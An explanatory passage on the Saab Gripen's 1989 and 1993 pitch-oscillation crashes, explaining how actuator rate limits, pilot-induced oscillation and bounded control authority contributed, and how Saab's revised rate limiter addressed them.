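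The Gripen fighter is unstable in pitch by design, which makes it more agile. Without correction, its nose would swing further and further up or down, so a computer constantly adjusts the control surfaces. Hydraulic actuators move those surfaces at a limited speed. On 2 February 1989, the first prototype began to pitch up and down as it came in to land at Linköping, and crashed on the runway. On 8 August 1993, another Gripen went out of control during a display over Stockholm, and the pilot ejected. Test pilot Lars Rådeström was flying both times and survived. In both accidents, large and rapid commands from the pilot and the control system drove the surfaces to their maximum speed.

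A limit on speed acts differently from a limit on position, because the surface eventually gets where it should be, but late. Suppose a surface can turn at 50 degrees per second, and the combined command swings it back and forth once a second:

| Commanded swing | Actual swing | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| ±5° | ±5° | none |
| ±15° | ±12.5° | 0.09 seconds |
| ±30° | ±12.5° | 0.18 seconds |

Doubling the command from 15 to 30 degrees doubles the delay without moving the surface any further. The delay arises because the surface keeps moving in the old direction until its position matches the command, which has already reversed. A pilot who sees the nose respond too slowly tends to push harder, which adds to the delay, and a correction that arrives late enough pushes the nose in the direction it is already moving. Engineers call the result a pilot-induced oscillation. Integrator windup is similar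 in that the executed output also keeps going the wrong way after the request has changed.

The control engineer Gunter Stein discussed the first accident in his lecture *Respect the Unstable*, published in 2003. He pointed out that a controller with limited outputs can stabilise an unstable system only within a certain region. In a simple example, a system's deviation x grows at the rate x + u, where the correction u must lie between −1 and 1. Full correction reduces a deviation of 0.9, but a deviation of 1.1 keeps growing even under full correction, at 0.1 per second at first and then faster. If the pilot's own commands use 0.6 of the available correction, only 0.4 remains for stabilising, and the controller can no longer recover from deviations above 0.4.

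In the Gripen accidents, the danger came from the limit on how fast the actuators could move the control surfaces. The aircraft depended on corrections that the surfaces could not deliver in time. The surfaces never exceeded that limit, and the accidents did not involve exploiting a proxy.

After the second accident, Saab changed the control system. One change, which its engineers Rundqwist, Ståhl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen described in 1997, was a rate limiter that compensates for the delay. When the command reverses, the surface reverses with it instead of first catching up with the old command. In the example with a commanded swing of 30 degrees, the surface would still move only 12.5 degrees each way, but almost in time with the command.
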